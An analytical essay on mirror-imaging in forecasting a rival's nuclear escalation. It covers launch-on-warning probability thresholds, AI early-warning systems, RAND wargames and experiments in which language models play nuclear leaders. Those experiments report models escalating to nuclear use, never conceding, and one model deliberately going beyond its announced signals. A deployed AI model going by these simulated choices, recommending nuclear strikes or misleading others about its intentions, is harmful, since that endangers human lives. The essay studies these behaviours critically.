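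In *PRC Views On Controlling Escalation In A Conflict*, Kaufman (2023) finds the same confidence in two decades of Chinese civilian and military writing. The writers believe that quantitative methods can eliminate human error and allow them to forecast, calculate and manage a conflict. Kaufman concludes that PLA planners dislike uncertainty more than risk. If so, a vague American move that US officials considered restrained could alarm Beijing more than a clear and forceful one.

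Sacks (2023) notes in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that American commanders usually separate deterring an enemy from compelling it to do something, while Chinese scholars tend to merge the two. Some of these scholars have written about using limited force to deter, but Sacks found little in their writings about which deterrent actions an enemy might mistake for escalation. Xi Jinping may not share these scholars' confidence.

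Geography and equipment can also lead two sides to judge the same attack as different levels of escalation. Some Chinese missile bases control both nuclear and conventional brigades, which may share communications. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) found that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such mixed targets in a conventional war. If the brigades shared communications, an American officer who cut them to stop the conventional missiles would consider this an ordinary military operation, but an officer inside the base would lose contact with nuclear launchers too.

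People misjudge where an action belongs on the escalation ladder even when they aren't thinking about a foreign culture. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many Americans supported a no-fly zone as a fairly safe humanitarian measure. NATO leaders rejected it because they doubted they could control escalation, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder*.

A writer in the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) compared the Ukraine war with Kahn's escalation ladder and judged that the ladder held up, although the war had skipped some rungs and reached others later than Kahn expected. A ladder that allows for skipped and late rungs can fit almost any war, so it is more useful for describing a war afterwards than for predicting the next step.

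Expectations about a single country can also change quickly. Kahn used to ask American audiences how the president would respond if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. By 1965 almost nobody predicted an all-out attack, and most people suggested using the hotline to Moscow. Kahn thought that only five years earlier, overwhelming majorities would have chosen a massive response. An analyst who assumes a rival shares the home country's threshold may be relying on a threshold that is already out of date.

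### The launch rule

Launching on warning is simpler to analyse than most escalation because leaders face roughly the same choice each time. A warning system reports an attack, the leaders believe with probability p that it is real, and they can launch or wait. Two kinds of mistake are possible:

- **Waiting when the attack is real** costs an additional L_M compared with launching at once.
- **Launching when there is no attack** costs L_F compared with waiting.

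The expected loss from waiting is p × L_M, and the expected loss from launching is (1 − p) × L_F. Launching looks better when the first figure is larger, which happens when:

p > L_F ÷ (L_F + L_M)

The right-hand side is the launch threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The threshold is 0.9 if a mistaken launch would be nine times as bad as waiting through a real attack, and 0.5 if the two would be equally bad.

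L_M is easy to overestimate. It covers only what leaders lose by waiting, mainly missiles, communications and perhaps their own lives, and therefore the ability to retaliate. It excludes the people the incoming warheads would kill, because launching would not stop those warheads. L_M may be fairly small for a country with many submarines at sea, but it could be enormous for one that expects a first strike to destroy nearly all its weapons.

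To see how the rule works, suppose that leaders start with a prior probability of 0.001 that an attack is under way. Their satellite system detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. In a million such situations, 1,000 would involve a real attack, and the system would detect 950 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms in the other 999,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is therefore 950 ÷ 1,949, or about 0.49, even though the system seems almost perfect.

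Suppose a radar also reports an attack. If the radar is as good as the satellite and its errors are independent of the satellite's, its likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950, and the probability of an attack rises to about 0.999. If it mostly repeats the satellite's mistakes, its ratio might be only 2, and the probability rises to about 0.66.

| What the leaders have seen | Probability that the attack is real | State with a threshold of 0.9 | State with a threshold of 0.5 |
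| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite alarm | 0.49 | Waits | Waits |
| Satellite alarm, and a radar that largely repeats it | 0.66 | Waits | Launches |
| Satellite alarm, and an independent radar | 0.999 | Launches | Launches |

Two governments that calculate the same probability from the same evidence can still act differently if their thresholds differ. If the analyst's own country has a threshold of 0.9 and the rival's is 0.5, a probability of 0.66 would lead the rival to act and the analyst's country to wait. An analyst who assumes the rival shares the home threshold would therefore wrongly forecast that the rival waits. Information about the rival's sensors would not reveal the mistake.

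An analyst who doesn't know the rival's threshold should say so in the forecast. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, about 40 per cent of that range lies below 0.66, so the forecast should be a 40 per cent chance of launch. A probability is less satisfying than a red line, but a president can see from it that an action likely to cause ambiguous alarms is dangerous.

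Leaders with a few minutes to decide are unlikely to do this calculation, and it leaves out some of their options, such as moving launchers out of their bases or telephoning the other side. They may also ignore probabilities and try to avoid the worst outcome, however unlikely. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives this reasoning, familiar from Pascal's wager about believing in God, as one reason why British MPs might back down from an automated nuclear threat. The reasoning is less helpful for deciding whether to launch, because launching wrongly and waiting wrongly could both be catastrophic. The decision would then depend on whether a leader was more afraid of losing the country's deterrent or of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The formula still helps analysts organise their assumptions, even if the rival doesn't use it.

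### Where AI changes the numbers

Nobody would really know an AI warning system's error rates. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Suppose the system's false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent in simulations but 1 per cent in service. After an alarm, leaders who trusted the simulations would put the chance of a real attack at 49 per cent, when it was really about 9 per cent.

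A better system can also make a mistaken launch more likely. If the false-alarm rate in the example really fell to 0.01 per cent, a single alarm would bring the probability of an attack to just over 0.9, and the more cautious state would now launch on it. The state would have a tenth as many false alarms, but it would act on them instead of waiting for the radar as before. The country it might strike by mistake would object to this change, but the state's own leaders might accept it because they would also miss fewer real attacks.

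Errors that two systems share are harder to spot than errors in one. The likelihood ratio of 2 describes a radar that confirms 95 per cent of real attacks but also confirms nearly half of the satellite's false alarms. The radar could repeat the satellite's errors if developers trained the software for both on the same simulations, or if a single program combined the two feeds before anyone saw them. An officer would see two sources in agreement and might conclude that the attack was real.

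The officer may not be an independent check either. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new AI system during a period of hype, and perhaps to underrate it later when it has improved. Overrating the system makes them less likely to look for its mistakes. A country's response to an alarm could therefore depend on how long it had been using the software.

AI could make it easier or harder for leaders to resolve a false alarm before they have to decide whether to launch. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives the share of false alarms still unresolved at that point as e^(−w/y), where w is the time leaders have to decide and y is the average time it takes to resolve an alarm. With 12 minutes to decide and an average of 4 minutes to resolve an alarm, about 5 per cent remain unresolved. Software that halved the average to 2 minutes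 would cut that to about 0.25 per cent. But if faster weapons reduced the time to decide from 12 minutes to 4, and alarms still took an average of 4 minutes to resolve, the share would rise to about 37 per cent.

Horowitz adds that the pressure could come from a conventional war. Leaders who feared losing a war fought at machine speed might give commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, or move towards launch on warning, before there was any sign of a nuclear attack.

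Fear of a disarming strike affects both sides of the inequality. It raises L_M, which lowers the threshold, and it raises the prior, because leaders who think the enemy could succeed find an attack more plausible. Chinese writers have such fears, and CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found that new technology had weakened their confidence in China's deterrent. With a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the satellite alarm alone would give a probability of about 0.91, which is high enough for even the cautious state to launch. The state with a threshold of 0.5 would launch on the same alarm with a prior of only 0.0011.

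An American analyst can therefore judge the threshold correctly and still get the forecast wrong. Knowing that Washington has no plan to attack, the analyst would assign an American attack a tiny prior and expect Beijing to do the same. Each side's prior can also raise the other's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could end up at war this way, with each side's fear increasing the other's through a "multiplier" effect. If American AI made Beijing more afraid and China raised its alert level, Americans would have a reason to raise their own prior of a Chinese attack.

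Some effects of AI would raise the threshold or keep leaders further below it. The *Introduction* to a Texas National Security Review collection on new technologies suggests that AI could help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis and so reduce misperception. Horowitz points out that militaries want systems that work, and that leaders dislike losing control over escalation. An analyst who knows only that a rival has put AI into early warning can't tell whether the danger has gone up or down. It would help to know how the rival tests the software, whether its sensors are really independent, and how much time its leaders expect to have.

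### Past crises and stated red lines

History is an obvious source of the numbers the rule needs. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a game-theory model of the Cuban missile crisis whose risk estimates suggest that the crisis came very close to nuclear war. Such a model depends on the modellers' judgement of how much each leader had to lose, and American analysts in 1962 misjudged how the risks looked to Khrushchev.

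Crises that ended peacefully also show only that the leaders' threshold was above what happened, not how far above. Some of the most alarming incidents never reached a leader. During the Cuban crisis, a bear at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alarm that spread to other bases. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had begun, and an officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. A history of presidential decisions would leave out this incident, although it helps show how a crisis changes the way people interpret an alarm.

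Analysts can use more cases by looking for factors that recur across them. RAND researchers studied six past crises and wars, then added Chinese and Russian views of escalation and the possible effects of new technology. This approach produces a list of factors to watch, but it doesn't identify the point at which a rival would escalate. There is even less evidence for China, which has never used a nuclear weapon. The subtitle of *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, by Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, accurately describes the task as "imagining" pathways to Chinese first use.

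Governments sometimes announce their thresholds, but they do it to influence the listener. Kahn described the "rationality of irrationality", meaning the advantage a government can gain if others expect it to act irrationally. A government that wants to deter its rival has a reason to make its threshold sound lower than it is. It also has a reason to stay vague, because a rival that knows the exact threshold knows how much it can safely do.

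The war in Ukraine shows how hard such statements are to interpret. Soon after the invasion, Vladimir Putin placed Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime", and by the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration was seriously worried that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons. The administration kept supplying Ukraine with arms but limited them based on its understanding of Russian nuclear doctrine. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but that alone doesn't show whether its threats were bluffs or the American limits kept the war below Russia's threshold.

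A Chinese scholar quoted in The Diplomat's *The Nuclear Shadows of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2023) doubted that Washington would interpret the Kremlin's red lines correctly and complained that nobody knew which step could "ignite a nuclear war". These doubts are a useful warning against assuming that Beijing trusts American judgement.

### Expert judgement and models of false-alarm war

When there are no data, analysts ask experts. In a survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, national security experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from impossible to certain, and the most common was about 5 per cent. Of the experts, 79 per cent thought that terrorists would be responsible. Barrett and colleagues, who used the survey, suspected that its design had pushed the answers upwards. An assumption that all the experts shared would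 be harder to notice than this disagreement.

Engineers have a more systematic way to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. They break it into a sequence of smaller failures, estimate how often each occurs, and combine the results. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues for applying this method to nuclear war, but acknowledges that doing so is much harder than for a nuclear power station.

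*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986), an early attempt at such an estimate, used American false-alarm data to model the superpowers' warning and launch procedures. It concluded that if both sides adopted launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. It did not estimate how often such crises would happen, and a leader might not order a launch even after such an alarm.

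Barrett and colleagues tried to fill in both missing numbers for the United States and Russia. They based their model on the American warning procedure, which has three stages:

1. One type of sensor, either satellite or radar, indicates a launch, and operators investigate. From 1977 to 1983 this happened between 43 and 255 times a year.
2. Another type of sensor seems to confirm it, and officers assess the threat. This happened twice a year in three of those seven years, and never in the other four.
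3. The officers report high confidence that an attack is under way, and the president decides whether to launch. No American case is publicly known.

The model requires less evidence in a crisis. An indication from one sensor may reach the president if operators can't explain it in time. This reflects American practice, in which intelligence that an attack was likely counted as much as a sensor's indication, and officers could treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. It also reflects the shortage of time. For a missile fired at Russia from the United States, the researchers thought leaders would most likely have 11 minutes to decide if they waited for both types of sensor, and 16 if they acted on one. For a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast, waiting for both would probably leave no time.

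Barrett and colleagues were unsure of nearly every input, so they gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. For example, they put the chance of a serious US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6 per cent a year, with 2 per cent the most likely, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. The table gives the resulting annual chance that either country would launch because of a mistaken warning.

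| Estimate | If leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Median | 0.9 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02 to 7 per cent | 0.001 to 5 per cent |

The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in one column and 5,000 times in the other, so the single figures deserve little weight. History can't narrow the ranges much. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war are enough to reject only estimates above about 8 per cent a year. Even at a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of going 37 years without one would be roughly even.

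Hellman's estimate that deterrence has about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year supports these results less than it seems to. It covers every cause of nuclear war, not only false alarms, and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequencies from Hellman.

The model's comparisons between scenarios are more useful than its total risk estimates. Moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time, cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year without preventing any false alarms. Taking both forces off alert half the time cut it from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent. If time matters this much, an analyst studying a rival's AI should worry at least as much about how it changes the time leaders have to decide as about its accuracy.

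Analysts most want the model to estimate the chance that leaders would launch when told of an attack, but there is almost no evidence for that estimate. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russia's warning system detected a Norwegian scientific rocket. Russia did not launch. For events that had never happened, the researchers used a formula that begins by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With one case and no launch, a formula of this kind gives an average probability of one in three. A second case without a launch would reduce it to one in four. The model is therefore much better at estimating how often a leader's threshold for launching would be tested than at estimating the threshold itself.

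It also assumes that Russian warning systems and procedures work much like American ones. The researchers acknowledge this and had little choice, since the false-alarm figures were American. But an analyst trying to avoid mirror-imaging would most want to check this assumption. A later RAND study by Barrett shows why by including two routes to a mistaken launch that apply only to Russia, one arising from a conflict near Russia's borders and the other from a false signal in Perimeter. Someone building a similar model of China would have even less data, because China has published no record of its false alarms.

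### RAND's game with human players

Models of false alarms leave out what happens when each side responds to the other. Games with human players put that back in. In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which describes a game set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all use large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, gives an account of the moves:

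1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision support system. This did little harm, because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on it.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, and set their ships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously. China only watched.
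3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank a Japanese cargo ship with no crew.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. These were the first deaths.
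6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. China declared victory, and the game ended with the Americans saying that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

The players seem to have disagreed about how serious an escalation it was to destroy uncrewed equipment. China could sink an empty ship and shoot down empty aircraft at little apparent risk, because it was killing nobody. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a vessel with people on board, and China then had deaths to avenge. This escalation did not require either side to misread a sensor.

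Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also suggested that escalation should be least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people have time to think and there are fewer deaths to avenge, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, the American and Japanese forces were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the riskier one, but the safer arrangement also left the initiative with China.

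This is not evidence about the real China. Either the game's designers or its players assumed that China would give many battlefield decisions to AI. China's centralised nuclear command suggests that its leaders might refuse to delegate so much, at least for decisions that risk escalation. The game also never reached the use of nuclear weapons. RAND called the work exploratory, and there was no second run in which people made China's decisions, so nobody can say how much of the escalation was due to the machines.

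In the exercise near the Senkakus, RAND found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, but China did not react to the missile defences. Sacks's framework suggests one reason such a signal might fail, using the example of an autonomous naval blockade that attacks any ship crossing a certain line. If the weapons are reliable and the enemy knows it, the blockade works as a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable case. If they are reliable but the enemy doesn't know it, the enemy has to guess. If they are unreliable but the enemy believes in them, the blockade is a bluff. If they are unreliable and the enemy has received no clear signal, both sides are gambling. A commander may therefore think that changing a setting has sent a clear warning when the rival doesn't know about the change.

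Running the same game many times with different players would show which moves recur, but experts' time is scarce. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played through a fictional US-China crisis. Language models are far cheaper, and researchers now have them play leaders in simulated nuclear crises, as in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). However, a model crossing a nuclear threshold in such a game does not show that a Chinese leader would do the same.

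## Using language models to simulate a rival

An analyst can have a language model play a foreign leader as often as the budget allows. As with RAND's Ivans, though, it is hard to check whether the model behaves like the real leader.

People run these simulations for two reasons. Some use the model to stand in for a person, as when an analyst asks it to answer as Xi Jinping, and this requires the model to resemble the human leader. Others want to know how the model itself behaves, because a rival might use something like it in a headquarters. For that purpose, the model only has to resemble the rival's software. Researchers at Chinese universities are already building military tools on DeepSeek's models, so an American researcher might give DeepSeek a crisis scenario to see what advice a Chinese commander could receive.

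The CIA uses a chatbot, which it spent two years developing, to let analysts talk to virtual foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The chatbot helps with the leader profiles that analysts compile from spies' reports and public information. If it draws on those profiles, it will repeat any assumptions analysts have projected onto a leader, and those assumptions may be more persuasive when the virtual leader states them.

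Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that war games between language models provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind real conflicts. This is a serious objection to using a model as a stand-in for human decision-makers, but it doesn't apply to testing software that a rival might use.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. They ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Another language model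 described the consequences of each day's moves, and its descriptions may have caused some of the escalation.

In the final version of *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues compare 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models. Each team played advisers to the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. For about half of the 21 possible actions, the models chose them roughly as often as the experts did.

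The researchers then described every member of a simulated team as a "strict pacifist" in one run and an "aggressive sociopath" in another, and found no statistically significant difference in what the teams chose. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the instructions emphasised discussion. The researchers called this "farcical harmony". The models did react to whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo, but their failure to respond to the character of the people they were playing is a serious weakness in a tool for simulating a particular leader.

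These models are now old, and they played American advisers, not Chinese leaders. Later experiments used better models and had them play both sides of a crisis.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

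On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose the one it would actually take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from an escalation ladder of 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale up to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. To imitate the confusion of a crisis, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one. The side affected knew this was an accident, but its opponent did not.

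The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. The 14 include both sides of the game the model played against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
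| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The totals in the last column make GPT-5.2 look like the most willing of the three to destroy the other side, because they include escalations caused by the accident rule. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because the program escalated its choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. GPT-5.2 was still hardly cautious, since an expanded nuclear campaign already involves many weapons. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, which it did once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

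The ladder also had eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The most accommodating action the models took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. Real leaders do make concessions. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and a model standing in for him that never conceded would have failed to predict how the Cuban missile crisis ended.

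Deadlines had a large effect. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other two models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances. In the 12 games that ended on a known turn, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Claude won every open-ended game against another model but only a third of those with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

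A simulation has to end, but a real crisis seldom has an announced last turn. An analyst who told a model that the game would end on turn 12 might conclude that Beijing was willing to take risks, when the model was reacting to the turn limit.

### Forecasts and projection

Analysts also have to predict what the other side will do, so the accuracy of the models' forecasts matters. On average, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Major conventional operations scored 80 on this scale and nuclear posturing 175, so GPT-5.2's average error was about as large as the difference between the two.

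The averages also hide much larger errors at decisive moments. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, which scored 250, although it had noted that desperation might override its opponent's restraint. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which scored 850, and won. Models that predict each other to within 100 points on an ordinary turn might be little help on a decisive one. Their record of predicting each other is also no evidence that they could predict the Politburo.

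Payne describes one kind of error as projection. Claude usually did what it announced when the action was low-level. In the middle of the scale, however, it went further than its signal 70 per cent of the time, and its private reasoning shows that this was sometimes deliberate. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap to "poor self-calibration", suggesting that Claude either misjudged how others would see its moves or could not control its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 failed to consider that an opponent might exceed its signals deliberately because GPT-5.2 itself valued consistency and restraint.

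That is a plausible reading, but GPT-5.2's mistake also had a reasonable basis. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and to the opponent an accident looked exactly like deliberate overshooting. Loss of control was a real possibility, but GPT-5.2 settled on that explanation too soon.

The overall pattern of errors is better evidence than any single remark. GPT-5.2, which was restrained in open-ended games, underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points, as it would if it projected its own restraint onto them. But if all models projected, Claude should have overestimated its opponents' aggression, and its errors almost cancelled out, leaving a bias of only 6 points. Projection may therefore describe GPT-5.2's behaviour in this game but not that of language models in general.

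### The leader's profile and the leader's goal

Payne modelled the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had a young, Harvard-educated president who worried about looking weak, and the other had an unpredictable premier who had risen from humble origins. Every model played both leaders, and Payne reports that each kept its own style in either role. He offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results.

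Changing the model altered the decisions more than changing the leader did. That is a good answer to those critics, but a problem for anyone who wants a model to simulate a particular leader. The profile did affect the models' language. Gemini, playing the premier, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", which is close to the description of the premier in its instructions. A model can therefore sound like the leader it is playing while making the same decisions it would have made as someone else.

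The goal a model is given may affect escalation more than the character it is told to play. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again after the designers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. The designers then told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

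The designers ran each version only a few times and could not tell whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explained the difference from Payne's results. Panda and Reddie offer a competing explanation, that the models learned from text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy, with much less about de-escalation. Both could be true. In some of Payne's scenarios, the country challenging the established power was told that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated the phrase when explaining why it had to press its advantage.

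If the goal has this much influence, an analyst cannot use a simulation to find out what a rival wants, because the analyst has to supply the rival's goal at the start. An analyst who gave a model Team B's account of Soviet aims would probably get a simulated leader who tried to win a nuclear war. This output would only repeat Team B's assumption, even though it would look like new evidence for it.

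### What a country's name changes

Most of these games used invented countries, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used real ones. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation, and filled in the names of different countries. They put each resulting question to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers.

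In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The table shows how often the recommendation was nuclear, for some of the countries and models. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

| Country the model advised | All eight models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | ERNIE 4.5 | GLM-4.7 |
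| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 9.6% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| India | 11.2% | 8.9% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 16.3% |
| China | 12.3% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| France | 16.8% | 14.1% | 17.9% | 9.0% | 26.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8% | 18.1% | 11.1% | 28.1% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 16.2% | 22.0% | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% | 30.2% | 19.6% | 55.0% |

The country's name clearly makes a difference. The scenarios were otherwise identical, and the differences between countries were statistically significant for every model, so chance variation between runs is very unlikely to explain them. The differences could come from what the models have learned about each country's doctrine or reputation.

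There is some evidence that doctrine influences the models' answers. Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, had the second-highest rate of nuclear threats. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But doctrine does not seem to be the main influence, because the United States, which has never made such a promise, had a lower rate than China or India, which both have. The low American rate does not prove that the models favour the United States, since a country with such strong conventional forces arguably has less need of nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues also decline to call the differences between countries bias, because nobody has a neutral standard for how often each country ought to make nuclear threats.

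Reputation is a more likely explanation for part of North Korea's score. If the models had simply learned North Korean doctrine, they should roughly agree about it. But GLM recommended a nuclear option to North Korea four times as often as Claude did, and Claude recommended nuclear options to France more often than to North Korea. So at least some of the difference comes from the model.

For the United States and China, the results depended more on the model than on the country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options to China only 2.7 percentage points more often than to the United States, but the rates for China ranged from 6.4 per cent with ERNIE to 19.6 per cent with GLM. Gemini recommended nuclear options slightly less often to China than to the United States. An analyst could therefore make China look more or less inclined than the United States to threaten nuclear war by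 choosing a different model.

Chance has a large effect on individual answers, although it doesn't explain the averages. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time, an analyst who asks five times has about a one in three chance of never seeing it. Asking more often would solve that problem, but it would not show that Beijing has a 20 per cent chance of making such a threat, because nobody has compared the runs with the decisions of real leaders.

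The wording of the question also limits what the answers can show. The researchers asked the model, as an adviser on nuclear decisions, how China *should* proceed, rather than what its leaders *would* do. A model might recommend restraint even if it would predict that Beijing would do something else.

A model given a country's name seems to draw on both doctrine and stereotype, in proportions that depend on the model, and any single answer is quite noisy. Researchers could separate doctrine from stereotype better by changing one fact at a time. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a model following that promise should recommend nuclear options to China far less often before an enemy's nuclear attack than after one. If China's rate stayed above or below other countries' by the same amount in both cases, the name would probably be having a more general effect.

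*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of six language models with those of students at American universities playing the same countries. The students had played China, Russia, the United States and others in crises over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, and in a disaster exercise about an American wildfire. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and options. The models made the same choice as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

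The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, which might make them poor stand-ins for a hostile leader. The comparison with the students has a more serious problem, because a model that matched them perfectly would have learned how students in America play China. An analyst who took that match as proof that the model understood China would still be mirror-imaging.

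### The language a model reasons in

All of Jensen's questions were in English, but a Chinese officer would probably use Chinese. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language matters by giving nine models the same problem in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised an invented country on the last move of a game for control of a resource. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told each model that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality.

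Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less willing to launch in Japanese, particularly when it did not need to:

| Position before the last move | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Already winning | 40% | 0% |

Touchent then varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately, using the game that Claude was already winning. Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when it was questioned and told to reason in English. Telling it to reason in Japanese instead cut the rate to 37 per cent. Changing only the question to Japanese had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate to 80 per cent. In Japanese, Claude often brought up moral costs that the instructions had left out.

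In the control condition, telling Claude to do its analysis in English raised launches from 40 to 93 per cent. This one-sentence instruction gave no new information about the crisis, but it had as large an effect as the change of language.

The effect was not universal. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese when already winning, but launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including the Chinese-made Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, and the Japanese result gives no reason to expect Chinese to make a model more cautious or more aggressive. Gemini was advising an invented country, so its restraint in Japanese does not simulate Japan's behaviour. It does suggest that an English-language test could give badly wrong results for software that reasons in another language.

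### One model in three experiments

Three of these experiments used GPT-5.2, so comparing them can show how much the task matters when the model stays the same.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose to use nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a named nuclear power | Less than 0.01% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Lead a country through a long crisis against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of appearances without a deadline, 100% with one |
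| Touchent | Advise on the last move against a country that cannot retaliate | 93 to 100% of runs, depending on language and position |

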